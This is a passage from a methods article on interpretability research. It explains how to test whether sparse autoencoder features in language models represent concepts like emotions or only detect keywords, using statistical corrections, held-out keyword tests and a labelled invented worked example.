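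Wang and colleagues combined these two kinds of test for five types of reasoning. For each type, they searched 400 passages for a suitable feature and kept another 100 for testing. They set a cutoff so that the feature fired on at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents, and fixed both before writing the control passages. For backtracking, the feature from an SAE trained on averaged passages fired on 66% of the passages without cue words, while the features from two token-level SAEs fired on less than 5% of them.

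The comparison favours the first SAE because the control passages were designed using words that activated the other two SAEs. The cue-free passages left those words out, and the passages without reasoning kept them.

The results also depend on how researchers combine activations across a text. When Wang and colleagues averaged one token-level SAE's activations over 128-token chunks and reset the cutoffs, the share of original passages that its backtracking feature detected fell by 31 percentage points, and the share of passages with only the cue words that it rejected rose by 24 points. Researchers should therefore choose how to combine activations before they see any results.

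### Uncertainty and thresholds

If *x* of *n* features pass, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the pass rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{x}{n}$$

If 12 of 24 pass, the 95% confidence range (*z* = 1.96) is about 31% to 69%. At least 17 would have to pass for the whole range to lie above 50%.

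The interval treats the 24 features as a random sample of those the procedure could have selected, for example with other text or another SAE seed. Features that split one concept between them tend to pass or fail together, which makes the true range wider than this interval. If a claim is only about these 24 features, the remaining uncertainty comes from errors in the tests.

Requiring a feature to pass several tests reduces false passes but increases false failures. If a conceptual feature passes each of three independent tests 90% of the time, it passes all three only 73% of the time. In a group of 24 such features, at least 17 would pass all three only about 69% of the time. Running the tests on features already known to be conceptual measures the false failure rate.

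Testing many features creates the opposite risk. If 24 word detectors each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, 1.2 of them will pass on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false passes among all passes. It ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *r* for which

$$p_{(r)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{r}{m}$$

Every feature up to that rank passes. The number *m* must include all the features tested, not just the promising ones.

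### Why a group differs from its members

A group of word detectors can look like a concept detector. Suppose a group has 24 detectors, each of which fires on a different emotion word. Each word occurs in 8% of emotional passages and 0.2% of neutral ones, independently of the others. At least one detector fires on 1 − 0.92²⁴, or 86%, of the emotional passages, but on only 5% of the neutral ones. The group separates the two kinds of text well even though each detector misses 92% of the emotional passages.

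*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) studied combinations like this in models that process images. Its method finds the feature that best matches a label such as "striped belly", sets aside the labelled images on which that feature fires, and searches for another feature to cover the rest. The combination counts as active if any of its features fires. Combinations of up to three features consistently matched the labels better than the best single feature.

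A combination of features that matched an attribute better did not always respond better to it. Klotz and colleagues edited images so that only one attribute changed, then checked whether the combination switched on or off as it should. With TopK SAEs on bird images, the match kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Pairs of texts that differ only in the concept are therefore more informative about a keyword group than a good fit to emotion labels.

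Klotz and colleagues also subtracted the match achieved by an untrained SAE, because a larger dictionary is more likely to produce a match by chance. The same correction makes sense for any search through combinations of features.

The features active on a phrase can also differ from the combined features of its parts. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put up to five adjectives in front of a noun and recorded which features were active on the noun. Some of the noun's features switched off, whereas a simple sum would have kept all the features for "shovel" in "yellow shovel" and added some for "yellow". Some of this is unavoidable in a TopK SAE because features compete to be active. A group tested only on "rage" may therefore behave differently on "cold, silent rage".

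### The held-out keyword test

This test shows whether a group covers more than the words used to build it.

1. Divide the keywords into two halves of similar frequency, with all forms of a word in the same half.
2. Select a group with one half, including every filter.
3. Measure how often the group fires on new sentences containing words from the same half, words from the other half, and unrelated words of similar frequency. No sentence should contain words from more than one of these sets.
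4. Test the same group on keyword-free stories and their neutral versions.
5. Swap the halves, then repeat with many other random divisions.

The generalisation ratio compares the three rates from step 3:

$$H = \frac{r_{\text{held out}} - r_{\text{unrelated}}}{r_{\text{selected}} - r_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

The ratio of the group's response on other words to its response on the words used to select it is close to 0 if the group responds only to the selection words, and close to 1 if it responds equally well to both. Running the test on frequency-matched lists of unrelated words shows what ratio to expect without a shared concept.

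A high ratio isn't enough to call a group conceptual, because a synonym detector can also produce one, so the test also needs text without the keywords. A stricter test divides the keywords by emotion, for example by selecting features with words for anger and joy and testing them with words for fear and grief. A group for emotion in general should pass, while a group of good anger and joy features should fail, which would show that its label is too broad.

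The overlap between the groups selected by the two halves of the keyword list gives a quick preview of the result. In Lan and colleagues' Pythia emotion group, 24 features had only 25 keyword matches between them, so splitting the list would give two groups that share at most one feature. The features might still fire on words from the other half, but not strongly enough for those words to be among their top five tokens.

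### When only a combination tracks the concept

In the opposite case, each feature covers only part of a concept. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that temperatures, ages and colours form curved shapes in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE can represent such a shape with features that each respond to one region of it, which the researchers call tiling. The SAEs they studied mixed tiling with redundant, overlapping features. An SAE might similarly have separate features for irritation, anger and fury. Each would miss much of the range, so none would pass as a feature for anger as a whole.

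The features in a tiled group are narrow and seldom fire together, so the group is easy to mistake for a collection of word detectors. Testing the features on stories that vary in intensity but contain no keywords can distinguish the two. A feature that covers mild anger should respond to mildly annoying events however they are worded, and less to extreme ones, while a detector for the word "annoyed" should respond to neither.

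To test a combination, researchers can train a simple classifier on the activations of a few features:

$$s(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i\, a_i(x)$$

Here *a*ᵢ(*x*) is the average activation of feature *i* on text *x*, and training sets the weights β. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) uses a method of this kind, called *k*-sparse probing. It picks the *k* features whose average activations differ most between texts with and without the concept, then trains the classifier on those alone, with *k* set to 1, 2 or 5.

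The training stories should be keyword-free, because otherwise the weights can just add up word detectors. As in the keyword-free test, the test stories should describe new situations. Each story and its neutral version should also be in the same set, either training or test.

The combination then has to beat four alternatives on the same test stories:

- the word baselines, which show what the remaining vocabulary explains
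- the best single feature, chosen on the training stories, which shows whether combining features helps
- equally large groups selected with frequency-matched words, which show whether the emotion list matters
- the same number of features from an SAE trained on a randomised model

A classifier trained on the full activation vector gives an upper limit on the group's performance. If it does much better than the group, the keyword list may have left out relevant features.

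*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* selects features by their effect on the model's emotion prediction instead of by keyword, and finds an average of 251 per model. This method can find features whose top tokens are not emotion words. However, it measures each feature's effect on the score of the emotion's name, so it may favour features that promote that word.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A team uses a list of 48 emotion words to select 24 features and writes down its rules before testing.

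- Each feature's target is the emotion its keyword names, so a feature admitted by "rage" has to track anger.
- A feature fires on a text if it exceeds the level it reaches in 5% of 1,000 unrelated passages.
- It passes the synonym test if it fires on at least half of 60 sentences with held-out synonyms.
- It passes the keyword test if it fires on at most 15% of 60 texts that contain the keyword without the emotion.
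- It passes the keyword-free test if it ranks more of 100 story pairs correctly than the better word baseline, after correction for 24 features. It must also fire on at most 15% of stories about other emotions.
- The team will call the group conceptual if at least 17 features pass all three tests.

Half of the 24 features pass the synonym test, so the plausible range for the pass rate is 31% to 69%. On the keyword-free pairs, seven features beat the baseline with p-values below 0.05. The fifth-smallest p-value is 0.009, below its limit of 0.05 × 5/24, or 0.0104, so five features pass after correction for multiple comparisons.

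The sixth feature ranks 90 of the 100 pairs correctly, compared with 78 for the baseline. Of the 24 pairs that only one of them ranks correctly, the feature gets 18 and the baseline 6, which gives a p-value of 0.023. The feature would pass if it were the only one tested, but it fails here because the limit at this rank is 0.0125.

| Pattern of results | Features | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on the keyword alone but not on synonyms | 11 | Token detector |
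| Passes with synonyms but is silent on keyword-free stories | 3 | Synonym detector |
| Fires on keyword-free stories but does not beat the baseline | 2 | Detector of associated vocabulary |
| Passes all three tests | 4 | Concept within the range tested |
| Mixed or borderline | 4 | Undecided |

One of the undecided features fires on 40% of the synonym sentences. Two others beat the baseline before correction but not after. The last beats it after correction but also fires on 70% of the texts that contain only the keyword.

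Four of the 24 features passed, a rate with a range of 7% to 36%. Even if all four undecided features turned out to be conceptual, the total would be 8, below the 17 required.

To test the emotion group as a whole, the team selects groups using half of the keyword list. These groups fire on 92% of sentences with their own keywords, 38% with held-out keywords and 8% with unrelated words. Subtracting the unrelated-word rate from the other two gives an *H* of 0.30/0.84, or 0.36, compared with an average of 0.05 for frequency-matched lists. The emotion group therefore generalises somewhat, but most of its response depends on the words used to select it.

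A weighted combination of all 24 features ranks 87% of the keyword-free pairs from new situations correctly, compared with 79% for the word baseline. Removing the four conceptual features and retraining the classifier lowers the result to 78%, so the advantage comes from those four features rather than from many weak signals spread across the group.

The team can report four features that track emotions in English stories, three for anger and one for grief, in a group that consists mostly of word detectors. It has no evidence that the group as a whole represents emotion in general.

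### Repairing claims that models share a concept

A study that compares a keyword-defined feature group across models may mostly be comparing features that detect particular words. The following changes to Lan and colleagues' procedure would show how much of the similarity depends on words.

| Change | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Drop the rule that paired features must share a top token | Whether the models represent the concept with features that respond to different words |
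| Compare with groups from unrelated, frequency-matched words | Whether the similarity is specific to the concept's words |
| Recalculate the score with only the features that passed the tests | Whether the conceptual features match, or only the word detectors |
| Use models with different tokenizers | Whether the match depends on splitting text in the same way |

Researchers can pair features without relying on shared tokens by correlating their average activation on each passage instead of on each token. This works with any tokenizer, and using keyword-free passages prevents the keywords from creating the match. A lower similarity score would be hard to interpret by itself, because the new pairs may be worse matches. Checking the pairs on passages not used to create them helps rule this out.

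Comparing only the features that passed requires enough of them. The four from the worked example can be paired across two models in only 24 ways, so a shuffling test can't give a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.04. The team would have to find more conceptual features first, perhaps in other layers or by searching the whole dictionary. It should also score equally large samples of the features that failed. If these score just as high, the similarity is not evidence of a shared concept.

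Jeong compares concepts across models without pairing features. The study gives 12 small models the same passages about 21 emotions and calculates each model's average activation vector for each emotion. The 210 distances between these vectors in one model can then be compared with those in another, even if the models use different tokenizers. The same method would work with the activations of a keyword group.

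Both models still receive the same words, and grief stories share vocabulary that joy stories lack. A third set of distances, calculated from averaged word vectors for the same passages, shows how much similarity the vocabulary alone would produce. Barenholtz's results for static word vectors suggest that it could produce a lot.

A low score doesn't show that the models lack a shared concept either, because SAEs can differ even when they are trained on the same model. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on a one-layer model and got an SVCCA score of 0.94 after filtering, far above the average of 0.376 for their Pythia-70m SAEs. Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds on each model therefore gives a realistic ceiling for the comparison between models.

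Gerasimov and colleagues found a likely reason for some of these differences. Features that seldom reappeared when an SAE was trained with a new seed still spanned a similar set of directions. In a simulation with known features, those confined to a two-dimensional space reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs recovered the space. A feature with no match in a second SAE may therefore be one of several equally good ways to describe something that both SAEs contain.

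### What to report and what to claim

Besides the selection record described earlier, a report on a keyword group should include the following:

- the rules and thresholds, with the date on which the researchers fixed them
- the model, layer, SAE and seed, and the languages and kinds of text tested
- the number of texts in each test, with their full wording
- the result of every test for every feature, including those the researchers could not test
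- the rates on unrelated text, and on features already known to be lexical or conceptual
- the number of features with each verdict, with intervals and the correction for many tests
- the results of the held-out keyword test and of the frequency-matched groups
- the training texts and baselines for any weighted combination
- any departure from the plan, with the reason

The wording of the conclusion should match the strongest evidence.

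| Evidence | Strongest claim it allows |
|---|---|
| Keyword selection alone | Each feature fires strongly on at least one word from the list |
| A higher score than frequency-matched groups | The group differs from groups for equally common, unrelated words |
| Passes with held-out synonyms and other senses of the keywords | The features respond to related words in the relevant sense |
| Passes with keyword-removed paraphrases and translations | The features respond to several ways of expressing the concept in the languages tested |
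| Also beats the word baselines on keyword-free text and is silent on the keyword alone | The features track the concept within the range tested |
| Only a weighted combination passes these tests | The group carries information about the concept, but no single feature represents it |
| Ablation also changes relevant predictions on keyword-free text | The model uses the features for those predictions |
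| Features that passed match across models with different tokenizers, and better than the control groups | The models represent the concept in similar ways |
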